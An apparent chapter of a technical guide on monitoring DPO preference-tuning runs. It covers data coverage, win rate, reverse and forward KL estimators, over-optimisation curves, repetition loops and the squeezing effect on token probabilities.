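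Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, describe exactly what the DPO loss leaves undetermined. If a model minimises the loss, it still does so after its probabilities for all the stored responses to a prompt are multiplied by a common factor and the remaining probability is divided in any way among the other responses. Logging the log-probabilities would show the common factor but not how the remaining probability is divided.

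Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether training reaches bad solutions. They built a small decision tree with three actions at each step, in which each path represents a response. They fine-tuned a recurrent neural network on the preferred path of a single pair and then trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC. Under all three losses, the network moved substantial probability onto paths that matched neither stored response, while the stored paths became less likely. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce this failure, but a single pair is far less data than any real run uses, so we can't infer from it how common the failure is.

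### What coverage adds

*The Importance of Online Data* asks how well the preference data must cover the space of responses before DPO can be trusted. It assumes that the stored responses come from the reference model, which covers a trained model if no response is more than $C$ times as likely under the trained model:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

Global coverage means that one value of $C$ works for every possible model. In the five-response example, $C$ must be at least 1,000, because a model could put all its probability on the loop, which has a reference probability of 0.001.

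Suppose DPO's implicit reward matches people's true reward with a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ over the reference model's responses. Under global coverage, the trained model falls short of the best achievable objective by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Without global coverage, some model with an equally accurate implicit reward has an objective of minus infinity, because it writes text that the reference model would never write.

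Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so $C$ is usually finite, but it can still be very large. If a response has a reference probability of $10^{-52}$, then $C$ is at least $10^{52}$, and the guarantee is vacuous unless the implicit reward is almost perfect.

Online reinforcement learning needs a weaker condition because it penalises reverse KL on the model's own samples. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the reference model achieves an objective of at least $-R$, because its divergence from itself is zero. The best model must do at least as well, so $R - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \ge -R$, and its divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this limit is 20 nats, which is still loose enough to easily allow model A.

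The paper then tests HyPO, a hybrid method that adds a reverse KL penalty to DPO. The penalty uses fresh samples from the model, which need no preference labels. The table shows results for Pythia models trained to summarise Reddit posts, averaged over three seeds, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
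| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The results were similar for a chat model. DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Both methods used the same preference labels, so HyPO's advantage came from constraining the text the model generates. However, the experiment did not count loops or other broken outputs. HyPO also trailed published PPO results on the summarisation task.

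Coverage is probably not the whole reason online training does better. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether online methods do better because their samples are more diverse than a stored dataset. They concluded that neither coverage nor the quality of the stored responses could convincingly explain the gap by itself. Their result weakens coverage as an explanation of average quality, but the loss still doesn't depend on text outside the dataset.

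### Why win rate separates the two models

*Preference learning made easy*, covered in the previous section, argues for win rate partly because win rate weights each response by how often the model writes it and each kind of prompt by how often it occurs.

Suppose a judge ranks the chosen response and the paraphrase equal first, the loop last, and the rejected response and everything else tied in between. If ties count as half a win, model A's win rate against the reference model is about 5% and model B's is about 66%.

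This is a reason to measure win rate, but not necessarily to optimise it directly in training. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning did worse than expected from its theoretical optimum, and optimisation difficulties seemed to matter more than the choice of objective.

### Whether shared parameters prevent such cases

The constructions above let the probability of each response move independently. A neural network cannot do this because it uses the same parameters for every response, so training on one pair also changes the probabilities of other responses. If the network learns what makes text good, loops might stay unlikely even if none appear in the training pairs.

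A simulation in *The Importance of Online Data* supports this objection. The model scores 100 possible responses by weighting 16 features of each. The 10,000 preference pairs cover only the first 50 responses, and the best response is not among them. During DPO training, the chosen responses became less likely, while the unseen best response became more likely. In a second simulation, each of 500 responses had its own independent parameter. The average probability of the unseen responses also rose, but training did not favour the good ones among them.

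There is also some evidence from real models that fixed pairs carry information about the outputs. In the Pythia run by Chen and colleagues, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was still close to its reference.

The first simulation had favourable conditions, though, because people's true reward was a weighted sum of the same 16 features and the stored responses varied along all of them. Real pairs often consist of two fluent, non-repetitive answers, so they carry little information about repetition. A feature that differs between them may then generalise poorly to other responses. Suppose that chosen responses have 200 tokens and rejected ones 150, and that the model learns to add 0.05 to a response's log-probability for each token of length. The chosen response's log-probability then rises by 2.5 nats relative to the rejected one's, but that of a 2,000-token repetitive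 response rises by 90 nats relative to the chosen one's.

No real model is this simple, but Rafailov and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. They took samples that each model wrote for held-out prompts and measured how much of the variation in implicit reward could be explained by the samples' length. Length explained more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more in runs with a tight KL constraint. They suggest that models with limited capacity rely on simple features, which could mislead them on unfamiliar text.

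Shared parameters explain why DPO usually works, but they can also cause interference and shift probability towards bad text. Kim and colleagues found that after one DPO step on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one became more likely, while unrelated responses barely changed. After one step on a whole batch, however, many chosen responses became less likely. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, chat models with billions of shared parameters went from refusing harmful requests to answering them.

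### Pairs that the model writes itself

A more practical objection is that a team can close the gap by training on the model's own responses. The best evidence is Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline IPO on four public datasets. Online training reached higher peak performance on all four and generally did better at a given KL divergence, even though only the offline runs included a search over settings. Generating the pairs with a model close to the starting checkpoint improved offline training.

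But online training did not prevent over-optimisation, since quality rose and then fell in both kinds of run. Pairs sampled before training also show only how the starting model behaves. The reference model in the example loops once in 1,000 samples, so a pair of its responses includes a loop about 0.2% of the time. *Preference learning made easy* constructs a case in which the dataset never includes the bad response, because the pairs are sampled from a reference model that writes only a good response and a mediocre one. A trained model can rank these two correctly and have a lower DPO loss than the reference model, yet mostly write a third response that is far worse than either.

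Sampling new pairs during training would reveal model A's loop almost immediately, because 99% of its pairs would contain one. But in 81% of the pairs, both responses would be loops, and DPO would then make one loop more likely relative to the other. Only 18% would pair a loop with a non-looping response. Razin and colleagues' safety experiment had a similar weakness, because most pairs its models generated contained two refusals.

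Even on fresh samples, the DPO loss doesn't measure quality. *Preference learning made easy* compares two models on three possible responses, computing the loss on the models' current outputs. The model with the worse loss (0.78 versus 0.51) has the better win rate (67% versus 54%). It writes people's favourite response 80% of the time, but its loss is higher because it ranks the two weaker responses in the wrong order.

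Iterative training can also make drift harder to notice. In the procedure that Kim and colleagues describe, the model from one round becomes the reference model for the next. Implicit rewards therefore restart at zero each round and no longer measure how far the model has moved from its original checkpoint. Keeping that checkpoint for comparison solves this.

### Degenerate text as rejected responses

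If the data contain no loops, a team could add some as rejected responses. In the example, this would reveal the difference between the two models, because the loop's log-probability rises by 6.8 nats under model A and doesn't change under model B.

Kim and colleagues' result then applies to whatever is still missing from the data. Model A could move its 0.90 probability to a loop on a different phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token loops, and there are also loops of longer phrases, missing endings and answers in the wrong language. Adding loops to the data can work only if the model learns from a few of them to avoid the rest, which again depends on its shared parameters.

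There is little evidence that this happens. In the closest experiment here, Cai and colleagues used gibberish as rejected responses, which improved their three larger models little beyond what fine-tuning did. But the experiment measured coding ability, so the gibberish might still have made broken text rarer. The effect may also be limited because a model can soon learn to distinguish an obviously broken response from a good one, after which the pair has little weight in the updates. Lowering the probability of a response that is already very unlikely may also cause the squeezing effect that Mouiche and Bahi describe, in which probability moves to tokens that already have high probability.

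Broken text may be more useful for monitoring than for training. An engineer could hold a few dozen repetitive or unfinished responses out of the training data and record their log-probabilities at each check. A sharp rise would be a reason to sample from the model immediately, but a flat curve would not rule out kinds of failure missing from the set.

### What to generate, and with which settings

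Finding failures that nobody anticipated requires generating complete responses from the current checkpoint. The prompts should resemble those that users will send, including the system prompt, conversation history and mix of languages. Each important group of prompts should have its own result, because failures in a rare group barely change the overall average. If Hebrew prompts make up 2% of the traffic and the model loops on every one, the overall win rate falls by at most 2 percentage points.

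The token limit for generated responses should also be at least as high as in deployment. *The Importance of Online Data* capped its summaries at 53 tokens, which suits a short summary of a Reddit post but would hide a loop that begins at token 300 of a chat answer. Generating answers to the same prompts with the reference model shows whether a fault was already there before preference tuning.

Decoding settings, which determine how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities, can create or hide a failure. Suppose that after each repetition of a phrase, the model has a 55% chance of repeating it again. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it would loop until it reached the length limit. Sampling from the unmodified probabilities would produce ten more repetitions in a row only about 0.25% of the time. A team that monitors with sampling but deploys with greedy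 decoding would almost never see this loop before deployment.

Sampling can also produce failures that greedy decoding doesn't. If a word from the wrong language has a 2% chance of appearing at each of 50 positions, greedy decoding might never pick it, but sampling would include at least one such word in about 64% of responses. Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, could remove the problem or leave it unchanged, depending on the cut-off. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared and can hide a loop that the model would otherwise write.

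Checks for broken text and comparisons of win rate should therefore use the same temperature, cut-offs, penalties and stop rules as deployment. Reverse KL, however, is an average over the model's own distribution, so an unbiased estimate from a plain average requires sampling at temperature 1 with no cut-offs or penalties. If deployment uses other settings, measuring both requires generating two sets of responses.

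## KL divergence from the reference model

Two runs with identical DPO logs can differ widely in KL divergence from the reference model. KL divergence measures only how much the model has changed, so it can be high because the model has improved or broken down.

### Two directions and the text each one needs

For one prompt $x$, the reverse and forward divergences are

$$\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right]$$

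To estimate reverse KL, an engineer has to generate new responses from the current checkpoint at every check. For forward KL, one set of responses can serve for the whole run, because they come from the reference model, which never changes.

Forward KL takes less compute than reverse KL but is less suited to finding broken output. It is large when the trained model has stopped writing things the reference would write, whereas reverse KL is large when the trained model writes things the reference would rarely write. In the previous section's example with five possible responses, model A loops nine times in ten and model B almost always answers well. Forward KL is 3.5 nats for model A and 2.5 for model B, while reverse KL is 5.9 for model A and 0.9 for model B. Model A's loop barely affects its forward KL because the reference writes that loop only once in 1,000 samples.

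Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write the reverse KL of a whole response as an expected sum over its tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right]\right]$$

Each per-token term compares the two models' next-token distributions after the same partial response, which the trained model generated. No term can be negative, so longer responses tend to have a larger total KL divergence.

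### Why an offline run has to generate text

DPO is derived from an objective with a reverse KL penalty, but its loss contains no such penalty. In the summarisation runs by Rafailov and colleagues, the final KL still depended clearly on $\beta$ under all three losses, but DPO's $\beta$ sets no upper limit on KL. They had to sample summaries from a model to find out how far it had moved from the reference.

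Averaging the log-ratios that the run already computes on its stored pairs is not a substitute for this work. In the invented pair from the first section, training lowered the chosen response's log-probability from −120 to −130, so its log-ratio is −10. Averaging such values would give a negative "KL", which is impossible for a true divergence. Other formulas guarantee a non-negative result. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation of one such formula, the result is still non-negative on text from any source other than the model being trained, but it no longer estimates either KL divergence.

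The exception is when the reference model already writes responses like the chosen ones. The average log-ratio of the chosen responses is then roughly the negative of forward KL. Rafailov and colleagues estimated forward KL this way on held-out data and plotted win rate against its square root. Win rate rose and then fell as forward KL grew, so a moderate decline in the chosen responses' likelihood accompanied better summaries and a larger decline accompanied worse ones. This estimate still measures only forward KL, which hardly reflects loops in the tuned model's output.

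### Three estimators of reverse KL

No one can sum over every possible response, so practitioners estimate reverse KL from samples. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three formulas that are now standard. Let $r$ be the probability of a sampled token under the reference model divided by its probability under the trained model. Then

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

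The $k_1$ estimator is the log-ratio from the definition. It is unbiased, so its average over many samples approaches the true value, but individual samples can be negative. The $k_2$ estimator squares the log-ratio, which removes the negative values but introduces a bias that is small when the two models are close. The $k_3$ estimator adds $r - 1$ to $k_1$. This term averages zero over the trained model's samples, so it leaves the mean unchanged, and it offsets some of $k_1$'s noise. Because $\log r$ never exceeds $r - 1$, $k_3$ is never negative.

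Suppose that only two tokens are possible. The trained model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives each 0.5.

| | First token | Second token | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
| $k_2$ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
| $k_3$ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.20 |

The true divergence is 0.193. The $k_1$ and $k_3$ estimators match it on average. The $k_2$ estimator varies least from sample to sample but is about 11% too low on average.

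Schulman compared the estimators $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for both $k_2$ and $k_3$. Estimating the KL to within about 10% would take about 40,000 independent samples with $k_1$ and 200 with $k_3$. With a true KL of 0.5, the standard deviations were much closer, at 2 times the true value for $k_1$ and 1.7 times for $k_3$, but the bias of $k_2$ grew from 0.2% to 25%. Schulman concluded that $k_3$ appeared strictly better than $k_2$.

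*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows that $k_3$ has no guaranteed advantage over $k_1$ and that its variance can be unbounded. Preference tuning can lead to this problem because it trains a model to avoid text that is still likely under the reference. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 while the reference gives each 0.5. The true KL is 0.685. On the common token, $k_1$ is 0.692 but $k_3$ is only 0.193. On the rare token, $k_3$ is 493, which brings its average up to the true KL. About 90% of batches of 100 samples contain no rare token, so the $k_3$ estimate is usually less than a third of the true value and occasionally far too high.

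Implementations also differ in whether they apply the formula to each token and add the results or apply it once to the whole response. If a sampled response has 50 tokens, each $e$ times as likely under the trained model as under the reference, its total log-ratio is 50, which DPO models reach in practice.

| | Per token, then added | Whole response at once |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 50 | 50 |
| $k_2$ | 25 | 1,250 |
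| $k_3$ | 18.4 | 49 |

The KL estimate for the same response ranges from 18.4 to 1,250, depending on the formula and the level at which it is applied. Only $k_1$ gives the same value at both levels. KL curves from different codebases are therefore hard to compare unless both teams know which formula and level they used.

Amini and colleagues propose a fourth estimator, using a technique that statisticians call Rao–Blackwellisation. At every position in a sampled response, both models compute probabilities for the entire vocabulary, but the usual estimators use only the probability of the sampled token. The new estimator calculates the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position and adds these values up along the response. In the two-token example, it would return 0.193 whichever token was sampled. It is unbiased, cannot be negative and never has a higher variance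 than $k_1$.

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators by comparing GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews. The new estimator gave the most stable results, and the alternatives brought no meaningful reduction in variance. It still needs samples from the trained model, because it must compare the two models on partial responses that the trained model would write. It also needs the full next-token distributions, which take more memory than the single log-probability per chosen token that many programs store. The extra memory is acceptable for an occasional check on a few hundred responses.

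### Measuring KL and penalising it

Online reinforcement learning also uses these estimators as a penalty that keeps the model near its reference. An estimator that measures the divergence well can fail as a penalty, because training uses its gradient rather than its value.

Tang and Munos trace the problem to the two ways a model's parameters affect reverse KL, through the log-ratio of each response and through how often the model writes that response. Differentiating an estimate on samples already drawn accounts only for the change in log-ratio. With $k_1$, this partial gradient averages to zero, so adding $k_1$ to the loss adds noise without keeping the model close to the reference. With $k_3$, it averages to the gradient of forward KL (which Tang and Munos call reverse KL, since papers disagree about the names). The biased estimator $k_2$ gives the correct gradient for a single draw.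 When such losses are summed token by token, however, the gradient still misses how an early token changes the divergence later in the response.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of using the KL estimate while training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with online reinforcement learning. They either added the estimate to the loss or treated it as a constant and subtracted it from each response's reward.

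| Estimator | Where it enters | Gradient for reverse KL | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| $k_1$ | Loss | Biased | Unstable |
| $k_3$ | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| $k_3$ | Loss | Biased | Stable |

Putting $k_3$ in the loss is the popular choice, used in the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. It trained stably but produced worse models than putting $k_1$ in the reward. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, Qwen's average scores were 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics with $k_1$ in the reward than with $k_3$ in the loss, and 19% higher on college science questions outside the training data. Llama's were 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on science.

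The estimators ranked differently in work on diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many positions at once. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), $k_3$ caused gradient spikes, the $k_1$ estimate fell sharply below zero as the model drifted from the reference, and only $k_2$ stayed stable. That method works with whole sequences, where $r$ can become extremely large, while Shah and colleagues applied their estimators to single tokens. This may explain why $k_3$ in the loss was stable in their work but not in the diffusion paper.

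A team can also use one estimator for the logged value and another for the gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a loss with the value of $k_3$ and the gradient of $k_2$. The logged value is then unbiased, and each token's gradient is also unbiased if the samples come from the current model. Plain DPO has no sampled KL penalty, so these gradient problems don't affect it, and an engineer monitoring a DPO run needs only an accurate KL value.

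### Win rate rises and then falls

The most direct evidence on KL and output quality in offline training comes from the 63 summarisation runs by Rafailov and colleagues. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, win rate rose as KL increased to a moderate level, then fell as KL increased further. In the loosely constrained runs, win rate also rose and then fell over the course of training, and most of these runs peaked about 25% of the way through the epoch.

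IPO ended with lower KL than the other two losses at the same nominal constraint and was less prone to decline. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger ones under the same settings. Rafailov and colleagues found similar trends when they applied DPO and SLiC to Gemma 2 2B with HH-RLHF, so the hump also appears outside Pythia models and summarisation.

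They described the hump with a formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted in 2023 to reinforcement learning with a separate reward model:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right]}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting a curve to finished runs. This $\beta$ is unrelated to DPO's $\beta$, which an engineer sets before training. Because $R(0) = 0$, we can read $R$ as a gain over the reference model.

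Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gain falls to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, where KL is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. The next table uses invented constants, $\alpha = 0.06$ and $\beta = 0.02$, which put the peak at a KL of about 55 nats.

| KL (nats) | 1 | 10 | 25 | 55 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (percentage points) | 6.0 | 11.7 | 13.9 | 14.8 | 13.9 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

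Win rate rises steeply with KL at first, then is nearly flat around its peak. Between 25 and 100 nats, the gain varies by less than one percentage point, well within the error of a win rate measured on a few hundred prompts. An engineer therefore can't use KL to locate the best checkpoint precisely, and doesn't need to, because checkpoints in this range perform about equally well. But if KL keeps rising, the model can eventually lose the entire gain.

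The formula's prediction error was roughly half that of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in $d$ did about as well as the formula, so the results support a win rate that rises and then falls with the square root of KL, but they don't favor this particular formula. The formula also can't forecast a new run's peak, because estimating both of its constants requires win rates from beyond that peak.

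The hump alone doesn't show that the growing divergence caused the decline, since runs with different $\beta$ values differ in other ways too. The HyPO experiment is better evidence of a causal role, because adding a reverse KL penalty to DPO resulted in lower KL and higher win rates.

### How much divergence the data can support

A team with more preference data can presumably afford to move further from the reference. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the KL budget should grow with the number of comparisons. They model each possible response as having a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a share $p$ of the responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they prove that the average gain in true reward, $\Delta$, satisfies

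$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The minimum reflects two limits, one from the KL divergence and one from the data. Picking the best of $N$ samples from the starting model gives a divergence of about $\log N$ nats and a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$, so a divergence of $K$ nats allows a gain of roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt, and no method can reliably do better than the best of those, however far the model moves.

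They advise increasing $K$ in proportion to $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks fitting the policy to errors in the learned reward. If $p$ is 0.01, the data term is 7.1 nats with 60,000 comparisons and 9.4 nats with 600,000, which raises the bound on the gain by about 15%. On this account, even a large increase in data justifies only a slightly looser constraint.

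To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. As they increased $M$, the highest true reward they could reach grew almost exactly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2 = 0.992$ for the 0.6-billion-parameter reward model). $\log M$ fitted nearly as well (0.990), but $\sqrt{M}$ fitted clearly worse (0.803). The same pattern held when they reweighted responses smoothly instead of picking one.

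These results concern selection from a fixed pool, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with policy training and human preferences to future work. Picking the best of 8,192 responses produces a divergence of only about 8 nats, whereas the DPO models in *The Importance of Online Data* ended at 45 to 69 nats. All of the divergence from selection comes from favoring higher rewards, while some of a trained model's divergence may come from unrequested changes in style or length. The slow growth with $M$ may carry over to DPO, but a value in nats derived from this theory should not serve as a threshold for a DPO run.

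### What an average can hide

Suppose 99 prompts have a KL of 2 nats and one has a KL of 200. The mean is 3.98, the same as if every prompt had a KL of 3.98. A random sample of 20 of these prompts has an 80% chance of omitting the failing one, in which case the mean is 2. Logging the median and the highest values alongside the mean reveals this kind of failure, provided the failing prompt is among those checked.

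A more awkward case is a failure that occurs occasionally on every prompt. Let $b$ be the share of the reference model's responses that are broken and $a$ the share of the trained model's. Sorting responses into two groups, broken and intact, discards information and so can only lower the divergence between the two models, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right] \ge a \log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

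If one in 1,000 of the reference's responses is broken, the lowest divergence compatible with each failure rate is as follows.

| Share of broken responses after training | 1% | 5% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible reverse KL (nats) | 0.014 | 0.15 | 2.8 | 6.9 |

Broken responses can increase fiftyfold, from 0.1% to 5%, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, far less than that of the successful DPO models described so far. Low KL can rule out near-total collapse into behavior that is rare in the reference model, but not failure rates that would be unacceptable in a product.

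### Length, loops and useful changes

Total KL can grow because responses get longer, even if the average KL per token stays the same. At an average of 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token response contributes 20 nats and a 400-token response contributes 40. Preference tuning often makes responses longer, so a doubling of KL may reflect only a doubling of length. As with log-probabilities, dividing by the number of tokens corrects for length but can hide large differences at a few tokens, so it helps to log total KL, per-token KL and mean response length.

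Repetition loops could keep KL low for a similar reason. Once a phrase has appeared several times, both the tuned model and the reference model usually give it a high probability of appearing again. The two models may assign very different probabilities to the start of the loop but nearly the same probabilities to its continuation. If a 20-token phrase appears 50 times and the models differ only on the token that begins each repeat, they differ on at most 50 of the 1,000 tokens.

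| Repeat | Trained model's probability | Reference model's probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 |
| 2nd | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 3rd | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 4th to 49th, each | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The loop's log-ratios sum to about 4.1 nats over 1,000 tokens, or 0.004 nats per token. A healthy 200-token answer at 0.1 nats per token totals 20 nats. If loops replaced such answers, both total KL and KL per token would fall, even though the output would be useless.

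The bound above raises the same concern, because a small KL doesn't rule out a large change in behavior. If the reference model loops in 1 of every 1,000 samples, a trained model that always loops, with the same distribution of loops as the reference, has a KL of only 6.9 nats, regardless of response length.

These calculations show that a loop can add little to the KL divergence, but how much it adds in practice has to be measured. None of the experiments above measured the divergence of looping samples separately, and the probabilities in the table are invented. Loops would add more if the reference model tended to break out of repetition. A team can check its own models by sampling from a checkpoint that loops and plotting the log-ratio at each position. If the values drop towards zero once the repetition starts, KL is a poor way to detect looping, and the team needs to count repeated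 text directly.

A useful change can require a larger KL divergence than a harmful one. Suppose a developer wants every answer to open with a one-sentence summary, which the reference provides 1% of the time. A model that always complies must diverge from the reference by at least $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. Now suppose the reference answers 10% of Hebrew prompts in English. A model that wrongly learns to answer all of them in English needs to diverge by only $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, and one that learns never to do so needs just 0.1 nats.

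### Acting on a level, a slope or a spike

A KL value is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the prompts, the length limit, the estimator and the reference checkpoint. A team that keeps these fixed can compare the value with those from earlier runs whose outputs people have read. A much higher value than in those runs is reason to compare the model's outputs side by side with an earlier checkpoint's, but isn't enough reason to discard the model. A value near zero after many updates suggests that training has had little effect, perhaps because the learning rate is too low. It can also mean that the evaluation code has loaded the reference model twice.

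KL rises in almost every run, so an increase is informative only alongside the win rate. If KL keeps growing after the win rate has levelled off or begun to fall, the model is moving further from the reference without any visible benefit, and the team has a good reason to stop and return to an earlier checkpoint. That requires having saved one, so it makes sense to save and sample more often early in the run. A steady KL is weaker evidence that the run is going well, because the model's answers can get worse while the average divergence stays the same.

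When the KL estimate spikes, the team should read the samples that caused it. With 256 responses, one with a log-ratio of 1,000 raises the mean by 3.9 nats. Sorting the responses by log-ratio puts that response at the top, where a reader can check whether it is unusually long, broken or in a new format. Rescoring the same samples with $k_1$ or the exact next-token estimator shows whether the spike came from one rare token inflating the $k_3$ estimate. If the spike persists across fresh samples, the team should pause the run until someone has read the outputs.

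The estimate can also be negative. Small negative values from the $k_1$ estimator are ordinary noise when the model is still close to the reference. A mean further below zero than sampling error can explain is a measurement fault. The most likely causes are samples from a different checkpoint and log-probabilities passed to the function in the wrong order.

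## Entropy and probability mass over the most likely tokens

An engineer can summarise a model's next-token distribution with two numbers, the entropy of the most likely tokens and their total probability. Together they help distinguish a model that has become too sure of a few tokens from one that picks words almost at random. The two models can have the same KL divergence, because it does not show which tokens gained probability.

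### How pushing down one token helps the favourite

A language model gives every candidate token a score called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total, so changing one token's logit changes the probability of all the others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out where the probability goes when training makes a rejected token less likely, and called the result the squeezing effect.

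They analyse a single next-token prediction in which only the model's last layer changes. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, a push of strength $s$ against the rejected token $r$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_r = -s\,(1 - p_r), \qquad \Delta z_i = s\,p_i \quad \text{for } i \neq r$$

The strength $s$ grows with the learning rate and with the size of the hidden vector. The next table applies these formulas to an invented four-token vocabulary. It uses $s = 1$, which is large enough to make the effect visible in one step.

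| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.450 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.203 | 0.359 |
| C | 0.140 | 0.102 | 0.180 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

When D is the rejected token, its probability falls by less than 0.008, while A's rises by 0.092. Most of A's gain comes from B and C, which were not rejected. Their logits also rise, but only by 0.25 and 0.14, compared with 0.60 for A, so their probabilities fall after the softmax normalizes. After five such updates, A's probability is about 0.98. When A is the rejected token instead, the update spreads its probability over the other three tokens.

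Rejected responses in an offline dataset often come from other models, so many of their tokens resemble D. Training also lowers the logits of these tokens the most, since D's logit falls by 0.99 in the first case and A's falls by 0.40 in the second. Responses newly sampled from the model contain more tokens like A, which may be one reason online training does better.

The only changes guaranteed for every distribution are that the rejected token becomes less likely and the most likely of the remaining tokens becomes more likely. Ren and Sutherland describe the other changes as trends, which are stronger when the distribution is peaked and the rejected token is already unlikely. If all tokens start equally likely, the probability lost by the rejected token spreads evenly over the others.

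The calculation leaves out DPO's upward push on the chosen response. At the first token where the two responses differ, both pushes apply to the same context, and their effects cancel on the logits of all tokens except the two that differ. After that token the contexts differ, so the cancellation is no longer exact. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing then dominates, but leave a full analysis of the two pushes to future work.

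DPO's weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks the update on pairs that the model already separates well. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies vision-language models, reports that the weight often doesn't shrink the update enough when the rejected response is easy to rule out. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and defines a score for finding harmful tokens before each update.

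### Finding the missing probability in trained models

Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the likelihood of the stored responses, rephrasings, answers to other prompts, unrelated sentences and shuffled words. All of these had become less likely by the end of DPO.

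They then summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position in a chosen response, given that response's preceding tokens. Over eight epochs this sum rose from −113 to −63. For a 100-token response, this would raise the typical top token's probability from 0.32 to 0.53.

In 2026, Mouiche and Bahi also found that the log-probability of the top tokens rose, by 5.85 in their Pythia-410M run on HH-RLHF. The dataset's chosen and rejected responses both became less likely, with the log-probability of the rejected ones falling by 26.35. The rise in the top tokens was far smaller than the one Ren and Sutherland found, though the two experiments used different evaluation prompts and training lengths.

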